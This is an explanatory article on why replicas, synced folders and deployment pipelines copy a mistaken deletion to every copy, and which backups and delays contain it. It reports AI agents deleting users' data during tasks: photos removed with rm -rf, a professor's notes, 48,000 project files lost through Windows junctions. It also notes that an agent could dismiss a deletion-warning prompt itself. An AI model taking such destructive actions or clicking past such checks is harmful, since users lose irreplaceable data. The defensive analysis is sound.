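# How replication spreads an AI agent's destructive actions, and what contains them

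## Why does a second copy not protect against a wrong command?

Replication means keeping the same data on several disks or machines so that a service keeps running when one of them breaks. It protects well against broken hardware but not against a mistaken command, because the software that keeps the copies identical carries out the command on all of them. The problem is decades old, but it matters more now that companies let AI agents (programs built around a language model that run commands and operate other software on their own) work on live systems. An agent that deletes the wrong database sends the same command through the same software as a buggy script or a tired engineer, so outages caused by people and scripts are also evidence about agents.

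Journalspace, a blogging site that opened in 2002, is about the simplest case, and it involved no AI agent. The site kept its database on one server with two drives in a RAID configuration (a "redundant array of independent disks"), which wrote everything to both drives. The site failed on 18 December 2008. Four days later the drives went to DriveSavers, a data recovery firm, which could not recover the data, according to BetaNews' *Disgruntled IT guy fells blogging site* (2009). According to the closing notice of 30 December, reprinted in Brent Ozar's *Why back up?*, both drives worked and DriveSavers had no trouble making images of them, but something had overwritten the blogs on both.

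Nobody established what caused the overwrite. The notice gave two possible causes: a catastrophic operating system failure, or sabotage by a former team member whom the company had caught stealing. BetaNews treated sabotage as the cause, although the notice said only that the company couldn't rule it out. The mirror would have copied the overwrite in either case, because it copied every write.

HotHardware's *Sabotage and Lack of Data Backup Sink Company* quotes the owner's complaint that the departed employee had set up automatic backups for the web server, which held the site's code, but not for the database. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Data Loss Dooms Blog Hosting Service* (2009), the only other copy of the posts was the mirror, on a separate drive in the same server. A few bloggers recovered old entries from Google.

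Journalspace's second drive was a *replica*, a copy that software updates automatically by repeating every change to the original. The site had no *backup*, a copy of past data that later changes to the original do not alter. The two are easy to confuse, and the site's closing notice described the mirror as a backup mechanism. A replica protects against the loss of a machine but not against a *logical error*, a valid command that does the wrong thing. A backup can protect against such an error because it is always somewhat out of date. O'Reilly's *Engineering for Data Durability* recommends backups because they are logically and physically separate from the main store, so an operational error "probably" won't touch them, though some backups are stored where the same command can delete them.

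### What the copies agree on

Schneider's 1990 paper, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, is the standard account of how copies stay identical. It describes a service as a state machine, which is a set of stored values plus commands that change them. Each command is deterministic, so the same starting values and the same command always give the same result. The first example is a computer memory with numbered locations and two commands, read and write. If three computers run that memory, start in the same state, and receive the same requests in the same order, they will do the same thing and give the same answers.

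Schneider splits the condition into agreement, which means that every working replica receives every request, and order, which means that every working replica processes the requests in the same relative order. Order matters because many commands give different results when run in a different sequence. For example, adding order number 7 and then deleting all orders leaves an empty table, while deleting first and then adding leaves a table with one row. Two replicas that ran these commands in different sequences would hold different data from then on. A mirrored database usually keeps the sequence the same with a *change log* (the write-ahead log in PostgreSQL, the binary log in MySQL), an ordered record of the database's changes that the replicas repeat from beginning to end.

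Replication protects against failures of individual computers, but not against a wrong command. If computers fail only by stopping, *t* + 1 replicas survive *t* failures. If they can also give wrong answers, surviving *t* failures takes 2*t* + 1 replicas and a majority vote. But if three replicas of a memory all receive commands to write a zero in every location, all three execute them, and the vote detects no error because the results match.

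Schneider addresses this problem in a section on faulty clients, where a client is whatever sends the requests. His example memory lets any client write anywhere, so a faulty client can "overwrite all locations, destroying information".

A stronger form of replication doesn't change the result. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed a protocol for the worst kind of failure, in which a broken machine may do anything at all, including lying and colluding with other broken machines. It takes four replicas to tolerate one such machine, and in general 3*f* + 1 to tolerate *f*. With four, it runs roughly like this:

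1. The client sends a signed request to one replica, the primary.
2. The primary gives the request a sequence number and passes it to the other three.
3. The replicas exchange two rounds of messages, until three of the four have confirmed the same request at the same place in the sequence.
4. Each replica executes the request and replies, and the client accepts a result once two replicas have returned the same one.

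One lying machine can neither reorder the requests nor pass off a false answer. (Castro and Liskov call the three other machines "backups", a common usage and an unhelpful one here, since they are replicas.)

The protocol keeps its safety guarantee however many clients are faulty, but this is not the protection Journalspace needed. Safety here means that the service behaves like a single machine executing one operation at a time, and that everyone sees the effects of a faulty client's operations consistently. Castro and Liskov say that this is not enough to guard against faulty clients. Their example is a client that writes garbage to a shared file, and all the working replicas then hold the same garbage.

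Their remedy is access control. The service checks who is asking, refuses unauthorized requests, and can withdraw a client's rights later. Designers can also build the operations so that no request, even a malicious one, breaks certain rules about the data. Schneider similarly proposes confining each client to certain locations, putting tests inside the commands, or running several copies of the client and acting only when enough of them have sent the request. These measures prevent a lot of damage, but they all have to work before the command runs. Withdrawing a client's rights afterwards does not restore the file. The measures also need some rule to distinguish bad requests from good ones, and an empty orders table will often satisfy every rule the designers wrote.

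In their 1999 paper, Castro and Liskov count a client as non-faulty if it follows the protocol and no attacker can forge its signature. By that definition, an engineer or agent that signs a well-formed request to delete the wrong table is not faulty. The protocol guarantees that the copies agree, but not that the command was correct.

### How little a third copy adds

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, the longer 2002 journal version of the same work, says that no replication technique offers much benefit when the replicas' failures are strongly correlated. It recommends using different administrators, locations and software for the replicas. This helps if an administrator logs in to one machine and wipes it, but not if the same administrator sends the deletion as an ordinary client request, because the protocol then delivers it to every machine.

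Reliability engineers have a rough way of putting numbers on this, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model divides the failures of a component into two parts. A share β has a common cause, and the model assumes that such a failure takes out every component at once. The rest, 1 − β, strike components independently. Applied to copies of data, it gives this approximation:

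chance of losing all *n* copies ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*n*

Here *p* is the yearly chance of losing one copy. The first term is the shared failure. The second is the chance that all *n* copies fail separately in the same year. With *p* at 0.01, the formula gives these yearly chances of losing everything:

| Share of failures that hit all copies (β) | 2 copies | 3 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
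| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The inputs are illustrative and were not measured on a real system. The formula also leaves out repair. Replacing a dead disk within a day makes the second term much smaller than it appears here but doesn't change the first, so in real systems the first term outweighs the second by more than the table shows.

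In the top row, a third copy makes total loss a hundred times less likely. At β = 0.1, it reduces the chance of total loss by only about 7 percent, and the fourth and fifth copies together add almost nothing. Shared failures keep that chance from falling below β*p* (here 0.001), however many copies there are. With three copies, the chance of losing everything doubles from one in a million to two in a million even if only one failure in ten thousand has a common cause.

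Engineers put β fairly low for physical equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, yields values between 0.5 and 10 percent depending on the component, and that an older checklist by Humphreys reaches 30 percent if every answer is the worst one. A replicated command belongs in the bottom row, at β = 1, which is above both ranges. At that value *n* drops out of the formula, so the chance of losing every copy is the chance that somebody sends the command, whether there are three copies or thirty.

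Anything the copies have in common raises β. Rausand and Lundteigen call these shared features coupling factors, and their examples include the same software, staff, procedures and interface. The corresponding idea in computing is the *failure domain*, the set of things that one fault, command or credential can destroy together. Journalspace's two drives made up a single failure domain. Reezle, a photo-sharing site that the same company hosted, was unharmed, so whatever hit the blogs did not extend that far. The widest failure domains tend to belong to credentials for the *control plane*, the interfaces that create and delete databases, volumes and servers. A login that can delete a server may destroy much more than one that can only empty a table on it.

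Adding copies therefore raises *n* when the goal should be to lower β. Baker, Shah and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, using a model of archives that have to last indefinitely. They counted human and organizational faults as well as hardware and software faults, and ranked the independence of replicas among the most important strategies, along with quick detection of hidden faults and automatic repair.

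### Recovery is a separate job

*Data Integrity*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering (the discipline of keeping large services running), states that "replication and redundancy are not recoverability". If a datastore syncs its replicas automatically, the chapter explains, it will push a mistaken deletion to every copy, probably before anyone can isolate the problem. The chapter describes "we have replication" as a classic but flawed answer when a team is asked whether it has a backup.

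The chapter also cites a study of 19 cases in which Google had to recover data. The losses that users could see came most often from software bugs that deleted data or broke the references between records. The hardest cases were slow ones, discovered weeks or months after the bug went live. The study shows what kinds of losses still reach users despite replication. It can't show that bad deletions are more common than disk failures, because the sample is small and comes from one company, and Google's replication presumably absorbs most disk failures before users notice.

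Unlike Journalspace, Gmail recovered after it lost a significant amount of user data in February 2011 despite its many safeguards. Google restored the accounts from tape, and more than 99 percent of the data was back before the estimated finishing time. Tape was a sound choice because a bug in a disk driver is unlikely to affect a tape drive.

*Containment* here means any arrangement that leaves at least one usable copy without the mistake. Suppose someone deletes the orders table at 12:00 and notices at 12:20. A *snapshot* is the state of a disk, volume or database frozen at one moment, so one taken at 9:00 can restore the orders as they stood then. *Point-in-time recovery* means restoring an older full copy and replaying the change log up to a chosen moment, say 11:59. A *delayed replica* deliberately waits a fixed time before applying each change, so a replica with a one-hour delay still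 has the table until 13:00. A *soft delete* hides the data at once but destroys it only after a grace period. Gmail's trash folder similarly lets users recover messages for 30 days. Google lists grace periods of 15 to 60 days as common and sees little reason to go beyond 60, because most hijacked accounts and damaged data are discovered by then.

Two measures describe how well each of these methods works. The *recovery point* is the latest moment before the mistake to which an operator can restore the data, which is 09:00 for the snapshot above and 11:59 for the replayed log. The *recovery time* is how long it takes to get the restored system working again. Improving either measure can weaken protection against a mistake. In an example from Google, a transaction reaches a replica in seconds, an export of the database takes 40 minutes, and a full backup of the underlying file system takes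 hours, with the restore probably taking as long as the copying did. The replica is the most current copy and the quickest to put into service, but the mistake also reaches it first.

Nobody knows how often AI agents send such commands. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026. In 92 of them something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of those harmed a real party. These cases include destructive shell commands but also control failures in physical machines, so not all of them concern data. The records don't give a rate because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident, and the counts depend on who publishes, according to the project's own page, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.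 They found that the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't report how any safeguards performed, and too few sources covered reversibility for them to analyse it. The registry is good evidence that agents cause real damage without an attacker, but it doesn't show how often somebody had a clean copy to go back to.

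## How does file sync turn one deletion into many?

For people who don't run databases, the replica is usually a synced folder. Dropbox, OneDrive, Google Drive and iCloud Drive keep the same files on a laptop, the provider's servers and every other device signed in to the account. A program on each device, called the sync client, copies the files. It often has to infer what happened from what it finds on the disk, so it needs a rule for how to interpret a missing file.

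In outline, the process runs like this:

1. The client watches a folder. The operating system alerts it to changes, and the client also scans the folder when it starts, to catch anything it missed while it was off.
2. It compares the folder with its own record of the last state in which the device and the cloud agreed.
3. If the record lists a file that the folder no longer contains, the client treats the file as deleted and sends the deletion to the server.
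4. The server hides the file and passes the deletion on to the other devices.
5. Each of those devices removes its own copy, at once if it is online and otherwise when it next connects.

The record in step 2 decides a great deal, as the four simplest cases show:

| Client's record | This device | Cloud | What the client does |
|---|---|---|---|
| File present | Missing | Present | Deletes it in the cloud |
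| File present | Present | Missing | Deletes it on this device |
| No such file | Missing | Present | Downloads it |
| No such file | Present | Missing | Uploads it |

In both the first and third rows, the file is missing from the device but present in the cloud. Only the client's record determines whether the client deletes the cloud copy or downloads it.

The sync client sends a deletion to the server when it finds a file gone, whether someone moved the file to the trash or deleted it with a shell command. When someone drags a file to the trash, Finder or Windows Explorer keeps it there until the user empties the trash. Agents mostly work by typing shell commands and usually delete with `rm`, which removes the file's name from its folder without using the trash. (In `rm -rf`, the *r* extends the command to everything in the subfolders and the *f* turns off the confirmation questions.) After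 `rm`, there is nothing in the desktop's trash to restore.

Recovery software could sometimes restore deleted files, because `rm` leaves a file's contents on the disk until something overwrites them. This mostly no longer works on solid-state drives. The operating system uses a command called TRIM to mark the blocks it no longer needs, and the drive can then clear them. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes a Mac on which an agent ran `rm -rf` over years of project files and family photos, and the drive zeroed the freed blocks before anyone attempted a recovery.

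### A test with damaged files

Zhang, Dragga and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran controlled tests of sync services, using damaged files rather than deleted ones. They damaged part of a synced file on the disk, then changed the file in some ordinary way and checked whether the damage reached the server. Their 2013 paper, *-Box*, showed that the services could silently pass local corruption to the cloud.

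The tests covered six services on two file systems, in eight combinations: Dropbox, ownCloud and FileRock on Linux, and Dropbox, ownCloud, Google Drive, SugarSync and Syncplicity on a Mac. When a program wrote new data to the damaged file, all eight combinations uploaded the damage too. When only the file's modification time changed, all but SugarSync still uploaded the damage.

A new timestamp was enough to make Dropbox's client reread the file in four-megabyte chunks. A damaged chunk no longer matched the client's record of the file, so the client uploaded it as if the user had edited it. The server then stored the damaged version, using checksums (short codes calculated from the data, which reveal later changes) to protect it, and the other devices received it.

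*Cooperative Data Protection* (Zhang, 2014) calls the underlying problem isolated protection. The local file system and the cloud service each protect data within their own domain, but the cloud cannot tell whether a change it receives is an edit or a fault.

*ViewBox* (Zhang, Dragga and colleagues, 2014) describes the team's remedy, a combined file system and sync service. A modified version of Linux's ext4 file system kept checksums to detect damaged data, and a helper program fetched correct copies of that data from the cloud. The sync client uploaded from "views", consistent snapshots of the file system held in memory, instead of from the live folder, which might be halfway through a change. In the team's experiments, ViewBox detected and repaired both corruption and mismatches left by crashes, with little loss of speed.

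ViewBox addresses hardware faults that look like edits, but it would not stop an agent's deletion. A checksum exposes a damaged block because the contents no longer match what the file system wrote. `rm` is an authorized change that leaves no mismatch, so the next view would be consistent but would not contain the file.

### Three deletions and where they went

In February 2026, venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a user's own files, to organize his wife's desktop. The job included deleting temporary Office files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. The agent's script ran `rm -rf` on the existing photos folder, which held about 15 years of family pictures, because the agent had mistaken it for a separate, empty folder.

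Landymore reports in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* that Davidov found the photos neither in the computer's trash nor in iCloud. If the folder was synced, this would be expected, because `rm` bypasses the trash and the client would have carried the deletion to the cloud. Apple's support staff then told him about an iCloud feature that restores files to an earlier point, and the photos came back. Apple normally keeps deleted iCloud files for 30 days. The story relies on Davidov's account and the agent's messages in his screenshot.

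William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and the current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (November 2026). Baude recovered the files through Dropbox and told the story as a public service announcement.

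Both men got their files back. In Davidov's case at least, they came from the short-lived backup that a sync service keeps alongside its replica. The synced copy had been deleted along with the original, but Apple's servers had only hidden the files and not yet destroyed them.

The third deletion never reached the cloud files. A Mac user had two installations of OneDrive, with storage folders totaling 145 gigabytes, and asked Claude which was stale. Claude produced a table that reversed the two, contradicting what the user had already told it. The user, not Claude, then ran `rm -rf` on the 93-gigabyte folder that was in use. OneDrive asked for a new sign-in, and the files were still in the cloud because the client had finished uploading them before the deletion.

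The table of cases above suggests why. The user had deleted the client's internal storage, not files in the folder it watches. If the client's record was deleted too, the Mac was like a new computer signing in for the first time, with nothing on the disk or in the record, and in that case the client downloads files. Files that OneDrive had not yet uploaded would still have been lost, and the user had not checked for any before running the command.

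A deletion spreads to other devices if the file was in a watched folder, the sync client had a record of it, and the device where it was deleted reconnects before anyone restores the file. Being offline only delays the deletion. A second laptop that is switched off keeps its files until it next goes online, so it acts as an accidental delayed replica.

Sync clients also make an exception for files that a user keeps "online-only" to save disk space. The folder shows a placeholder while the contents stay in the cloud. OneDrive's "Free up space" command turns a normal file into a placeholder, and the client doesn't treat that as a deletion. An agent asked to clear disk space could instead run `rm` on the same files. That would free as much space, but the client would also delete the files from the cloud.

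### A folder full of links

A developer lost files in September 2026 after asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to update a mirror of a project on a Windows machine. No sync service was involved, but the case is relevant because what looked like a second copy of the files was partly a set of links to the first. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the mirror was a testing environment for software that analyses historical stock-options data, and the agent had completed most of its other tasks.

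The most detailed account is Antipov's (2026) *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, which is in Russian. According to Antipov, the agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement that would delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 directory junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. These junctions led into the working project.

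A program that deletes a folder normally erases each file in it and does the same in each subfolder. When it reaches a junction, which is a link to another folder, it should remove the link without following it. The agent's script followed the junction and erased the contents of the live project when it was supposed to be cleaning up the mirror.

The script logged 55,550 deleted files, 7,332 from the old mirror and the other 48,218 from the working project. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that this took 103 seconds, or about 540 deletions a second. The agent then told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

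Programmers have made the same mistake without an agent. Until version 3.8, released in 2019, Python's standard function for deleting a folder tree followed Windows junctions, which are links to other folders, and deleted the contents of those folders before removing the links.

The project's history was stored in Git, the standard tool for recording versions of code. But Git keeps that history in a hidden folder inside the project, and the script damaged that folder too. The developer admitted to having no current copy in a remote repository. All the published accounts go back to one Reddit post, since deleted, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost.

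A link gives the data a second name without copying it. In the beta-factor model, *n* was still 1 for everything behind the junctions, however complete the mirror looked in a file browser. The live project, the mirror and the Git history were also in a single failure domain, because one script running under one user account could write to all three. An ordinary synced folder might have left this developer better off. The client would have copied the deletions to the service, but the service would probably have kept the deleted files for some weeks.

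### How long the cloud keeps a deleted file

The four large services have long used similar limits. These limits do change and vary by plan, so the limit shown in the user's own account is the one that applies.

| Service | Deleted files | Earlier versions of a file |
|---|---|---|
| Dropbox | 30 days on basic personal plans, 180 days or a year on professional and business plans | Same periods |
| OneDrive | 30 days for personal accounts, 93 for work and school accounts | Last 25 versions for personal accounts |
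| Google Drive | 30 days in the trash | 30 days or 100 versions for files other than Google's own documents |
| iCloud Drive | 30 days | Only for documents in apps that save versions, such as Pages |

Thirty days is plenty of time to recover deleted files when the agent reports its mistake within minutes, as it did to Davidov. It leaves less margin for an archive that nobody opens for a month or more. Even the 60 days that Google treats as a sensible maximum might not be enough for a folder of old photographs.

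The column on versions matters when an agent overwrites a file instead of deleting it, because the trash then contains nothing to restore. A limit on the number of versions can be reached much sooner than a limit in days. Suppose an agent garbles a document on its first save and then saves it once a minute, and the service stores each save as a version. With a limit of 25, the last good version disappears in less than half an hour.

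After a large accident, restoring files one by one is impractical. On some paid plans, Dropbox and OneDrive can roll a whole folder or account back to an earlier date. This also undoes legitimate work done since then, so the user has to save that work separately first.

Dropbox can send an email after someone deletes a large number of files. OneDrive's Windows client can step in before the deletion reaches the cloud. By default, if a user deletes more than 200 files from the local folder within a short time, the client asks whether to remove them from the cloud too or restore them. The script in the September case would have passed 200 files in under half a second. But a year of lecture notes could easily be fewer than 200 files, so Baude might never have seen the prompt. Users who have ticked the prompt's option to always remove the files get no further warnings, and an agent that can click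 buttons on the screen could answer the prompt itself.

How much an agent can destroy for good depends on what kind of access it has. One that can only run commands in the local folder produces ordinary deletions, which the server keeps for the usual period. One that controls a browser signed in to the account can open the trash and empty it, as the user could, and on all four services that normally puts the files out of the user's reach. Programs that connect to Google Drive directly don't even need the second step, because Google's programming interface includes a delete command that skips the trash. (Cloud hosting companies' interfaces raise the same difficulty for databases and disks.)

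An administrator of Google Workspace, Google's service for organizations, can also restore a user's files for up to 25 days after the user empties the trash. These recoverable files are safe from an agent using the employee's login, but not from one using the administrator's. People with personal accounts can get similar protection by copying their files to an external disk and unplugging it before the agent starts work.

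## What does a mistaken statement do in a mirrored database?

A sync client has to work out from a missing file that somebody deleted it. A mirrored database has nothing to infer. One server, the *primary*, accepts all the changes and writes them to its change log, and the replicas repeat the log. (PostgreSQL's manual calls a replica a standby, and MySQL's calls the primary the source.)

Suppose an agent, a script or a person is deleting the test orders from a shop's database. In SQL, the language most of these databases use, the right statement is `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'test'`. The WHERE clause limits the deletion to test orders. Without it, `DELETE FROM orders` is still valid, but it deletes every order in the table.

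With PostgreSQL and one replica, the deletion travels like this:

1. The primary marks each row as deleted and writes a log record for it.
2. It streams these records to the replica while the statement is still running. The replica applies them, but queries there still return all ten million orders.
3. The statement finishes and the transaction commits, which makes it final. Most client programs commit automatically after each statement. The primary adds a commit record to the log.
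4. The replica replays the commit record. Any query that starts there afterwards finds an empty table.

Step 2 contradicts a sentence in the PostgreSQL manual, reproduced in Crunchy Data's *Log-Shipping Standby Servers*, that says log records leave the primary after the commit. Albe (2025) explained in *Inaccurate statement about log shipping replication mode*, on the project's documentation mailing list, that they can leave earlier. The replica may therefore have done nearly all the work by the time of the commit, with one small record still to come. Cancelling the statement before the commit saves the rows on both servers, but after the commit neither server has a transaction left to roll back.

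### What the replica has when the primary confirms

Replication is *asynchronous* if the primary confirms a commit without waiting for any replica, and *synchronous* if it waits. PostgreSQL is asynchronous by default. An administrator who names a synchronous replica can also choose how far that replica must have got, using a setting called `synchronous_commit`. PostgreSQL's *Write Ahead Log* lists five levels:

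| Setting | What has happened when the client gets its confirmation |
|---|---|
| `off` | Possibly nothing on any disk yet |
| `local` | The primary has saved the commit record on its own disk |
| `remote_write` | The replica has also written the record to its file system, though a crash of its operating system could still lose it |
| `on` (default) | The replica has also saved the record on disk |
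| `remote_apply` | The replica has also applied the change, so queries there see it |

Each step down the table as far as `on` reduces what a crash can destroy but lengthens the wait at every commit. The last step, to `remote_apply`, lengthens the wait again, and its only benefit is that the change becomes visible on the replica sooner. For a mistaken DELETE, the ranking is reversed. Under `remote_apply`, the orders are already gone from the replica when the confirmation appears. Under asynchronous replication, the replica may still have them for a moment because it is behind.

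### Logging the statement or the rows

MySQL can log the same deletion in two ways, according to the manual page *Binary Logging Formats*. In statement-based logging, the log contains the text of the statement and each replica runs it. In row-based logging, the default, the log lists the rows that changed. A mixed format switches between the two. According to the manual, the choice of format is deprecated and row-based logging is expected to become the only one.

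Oracle's *MySQL 8.4 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 8.4* lists smaller logs as an advantage of statement-based logging when a deletion affects many rows. If each order takes up 200 bytes, mistakenly deleting ten million orders adds about two gigabytes to a row-based log but only a single line of text to a statement-based log.

The replicas end up empty whether the log records the statement or the individual row changes, provided they matched the primary beforehand. If a replica had extra orders, the statement would delete those too, while a row-based log would leave them in place. The row-based log is bulky, but by default it includes the old contents of every deleted row, so a suitable tool can turn the deletions back into insertions for as long as the server keeps the log.

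MySQL also differs from PostgreSQL in timing. It normally holds back a transaction's log entries until the commit, so the replica starts deleting only after the primary has finished. If ten million deletions took the primary five minutes, the replica may also need several minutes, and queries on it still return the orders until it finishes. If an operator stops the replica's applying thread during that time, the replica rolls back the unfinished transaction and keeps a complete orders table, at least with InnoDB, MySQL's standard storage engine.

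### Dropping the table

`DROP TABLE orders` removes the table's definition along with its rows. PostgreSQL's log records the removal of the definition and lists the files to delete, and the replica deletes its own copies when it replays the commit. MySQL logs the text of the statement, even in row-based mode. Neither log entry contains the rows, so the table can't be rebuilt from it, and dropping ten million rows takes little longer than dropping ten, which leaves hardly any time to cancel.

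A query reading the table on the replica can delay the drop there. PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* describes this case. On a single server, DROP TABLE would wait for the query to finish, but the primary has no information about queries on the replica, so it goes ahead. When the log record arrives, the replica can either delay applying it and everything behind it in the log, or cancel the query. It cannot skip the drop, because the action has already happened on the primary and the standby "must not fail to apply it".

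The default wait is 30 seconds, according to interdb.jp's *How to Conduct Streaming Replication*. An administrator who uses a replica for long reports can make the wait unlimited. A two-hour report on the orders table would then keep the table on that replica until the report finished, and all later changes would queue behind the drop.

The mistaken DELETE causes no such conflict, because a query already running continues to see the data as it stood when the query began. An export of the whole database already under way on the replica would still write out all ten million orders, unless PostgreSQL's later cleanup of the deleted rows cancelled it first. With the drop, the replica would cancel the export after 30 seconds.

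A replica made with PostgreSQL's *logical replication* does keep the table. This method sends row changes to a separate database that subscribes to them, whereas the usual method copies changes to the files on disk. PostgreSQL's *Restrictions* notes that logical replication does not carry commands that alter the structure of the database, such as DROP TABLE. Version 19, released on 19 November 2026, still does not replicate these commands, according to Bytebase, which sells database tools.

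Logical replication doesn't copy structural changes such as DROP TABLE, but this protects the subscriber only by accident and against little else. Logical replication does copy DELETE and TRUNCATE, a command that empties a table without going through it row by row. Teams also have to keep the structure of the two databases in step by hand, so a script that runs every structural change on both would drop both tables. Configuring the subscription's source to leave out deletions and truncations is more dependable. The subscriber then keeps every order it has received, although a mistaken UPDATE can still overwrite those orders.

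### How long the replica stays behind

*Replication lag* is the time between a commit on the primary and the same change appearing on a replica. According to Crunchy Data, the lag in PostgreSQL's streaming replication is typically under one second if the replica can keep up with the load. Someone who sees "DELETE 10000000" needs longer than that to understand it, connect to another server and type a command. If an agent ran the statement, a person may not read about it for several minutes.

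Lag does sometimes grow much longer. Heavy load, a slow network or a conflicting query can all cause it. In June 2026 Lubaczewski (2026), in *Why is WAL-file based replica stuck for long time (hour?) in IPC:RecoveryConflictSnapshot*, asked PostgreSQL's user mailing list about a replica whose replay had stopped for perhaps an hour, although no transactions were running on it. A mistaken deletion during that hour would have left the replica's data intact. But nobody can count on this, and administrators work to keep lag short because it makes reads out of date. (A delayed replica is another matter, since its operator knows how long the wait is.)

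An operator who notices the mistake at once should still try to pause replay on one replica, preferably the one furthest behind. PostgreSQL does this with `pg_wal_replay_pause()` and MySQL with `STOP REPLICA SQL_THREAD`. Pausing causes little disruption, because the primary and the other replicas keep running. If the replica has not yet replayed the commit, it still has the orders, and the operator can copy them back into the primary. If it has already replayed the commit, pausing it will not recover them.

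### Why failover doesn't help

*Failover* means promoting a replica to primary when the old primary stops working. Automated failover programs check whether the server is running and reachable. A server with an empty orders table passes those checks, so a mistaken DELETE doesn't normally trigger a failover.

Somebody might start a failover by hand, hoping that the replica has not yet applied the deletion. Even if it hasn't, promotion can apply it, because a PostgreSQL replica replays whatever log is immediately available in the archive or on its own disk before it takes over. If that log includes the deletion, the replica becomes a primary with an empty table. Failover tools tend to choose the replica that has received the most log. That is the right choice after a crash, since it loses the fewest transactions, but that replica is also the most likely to have received the deletion.

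Pausing replay doesn't prevent this. In older versions of PostgreSQL, a paused replica stayed paused when somebody tried to promote it. In *Prefer standby promotion over recovery pause*, Fujii announced to the project's developers that promotion would now end the pause and let replay continue, because most people who request a promotion want the server to take over as soon as possible. An older version of repmgr, a tool that manages PostgreSQL failover, also resumed paused replay automatically when the primary failed.

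An operator who has paused replay on a replica before it applies a deletion should first turn off automatic failover and copy the affected table out. To make the replica the new primary without the deletion, the operator must explicitly instruct it to stop replay just before the deletion, which is a form of point-in-time recovery.

### When replicas spread damage that nobody ordered

The deletions above reached every copy because replication worked correctly. Replication software can also have bugs that spread damage from one faulty disk to healthy copies. In *Redundancy Does Not Imply Fault Tolerance* (2017), Ganesan, Alagappan and colleagues looked for such bugs in eight distributed storage systems: Redis, ZooKeeper, Cassandra, Kafka, RethinkDB, MongoDB, LogCabin and CockroachDB. The study did not involve an AI agent.

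The team ran each system on a small cluster of servers that held copies of the same data. Under one server they placed a file system that introduced one fault in one block, either corrupted contents or an error when the server tried to read or write. They then had a client read or update the data and watched both the faulty server and the cluster. The other servers had intact copies that could have been used for a repair, but the systems did not consistently use them, and a single fault could lead to lost data, corrupted answers or an unavailable service.

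In three of the systems, the fault could spread to healthy copies or make the whole cluster lose data:

- **Redis** kept no checksums for the user data in its log file, so the leader (its primary) did not notice a corrupted value. When the followers next synchronized with the leader, they replaced their good copies with the bad one.
- **Cassandra** has no leader. When copies disagreed during a read, it kept the newest, and if the timestamps were equal it kept the value that came later in alphabetical order. If a fault turned "blue" into "zlue", the corrupted value won and Cassandra wrote it to the healthy servers. If the fault produced "alue", the healthy value won and repaired the damage. Cassandra checked user data for corruption only if compression was on.
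- **Kafka**, which stores streams of messages, discarded a corrupted log entry and everything after it. It still counted the server as up to date, so that server could become leader, and the missing messages were then lost to the whole cluster. ZooKeeper, MongoDB and LogCabin did not let a server that had lost log entries become leader.

Kafka's reaction makes sense after a crash, because a server that loses power during a write leaves a half-finished entry at the end of its log, which is safe to discard. Ganesan and colleagues found that several systems failed to distinguish such an entry from a block that was corrupted later and had valid entries after it.

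The experiment used versions from around 2016, one of them a beta, so current releases may behave differently. It also can't show how often such losses occur, because the team created the faults themselves. But it does show that intact replicas don't always protect against hardware faults, even though people install them for that purpose.

Developers can fix these bugs with checksums, stricter leader elections and repair from a healthy copy. None of these would stop the mistaken DELETE because, like `rm` in a synced folder, it leaves no mismatch between the copies to detect.

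### What replicas do well

Most disk failures strike one machine at a time. In the beta-factor model, these are independent failures, against which extra copies help greatly. A PostgreSQL replica can typically take over within moments, whereas restoring a backup and replaying the log takes much longer. The primary can send its log over any distance, so a replica in another city can survive a fire that destroys the first site. With synchronous replication, a crash loses confirmed transactions only if both servers fail together. Replicas also reduce the primary's load by handling read queries. A company that replaced its replicas with nightly backups would lose up to a day of orders whenever a disk failed.

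An agent that only needs to read data can work on a replica instead of the primary. PostgreSQL rejects DELETE, TRUNCATE and DROP on a replica, but some functions called there can still change things outside the database.

A replica blocks an agent's writes only until failover. When the replica becomes the primary, existing connections stay open and can write from then on. An agent could then delete data through the connection it already had if its account has the necessary rights, so the account needs to be read-only too.

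## How does a delivery pipeline carry one bad change everywhere?

An agent with a read-only database account can still delete orders if it can change the shop's code. Most software companies now release new code through a *delivery pipeline*, a series of programs that tests each change and installs it on the company's servers. The pipeline logs in to the databases with its own accounts. Engineers call this process CI/CD, which stands for continuous integration (testing every change against the rest of the code as soon as somebody submits it) and continuous delivery or deployment (releasing the changes that pass).

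Suppose the shop now keeps its orders in ten regional databases, each with a primary and two replicas. Someone asks an agent to remove the test orders everywhere. The agent writes a *migration*, a script that changes the structure or contents of a database and that the pipeline runs once on each one. The script should include a WHERE clause but contains only `DELETE FROM orders`. It then travels like this:

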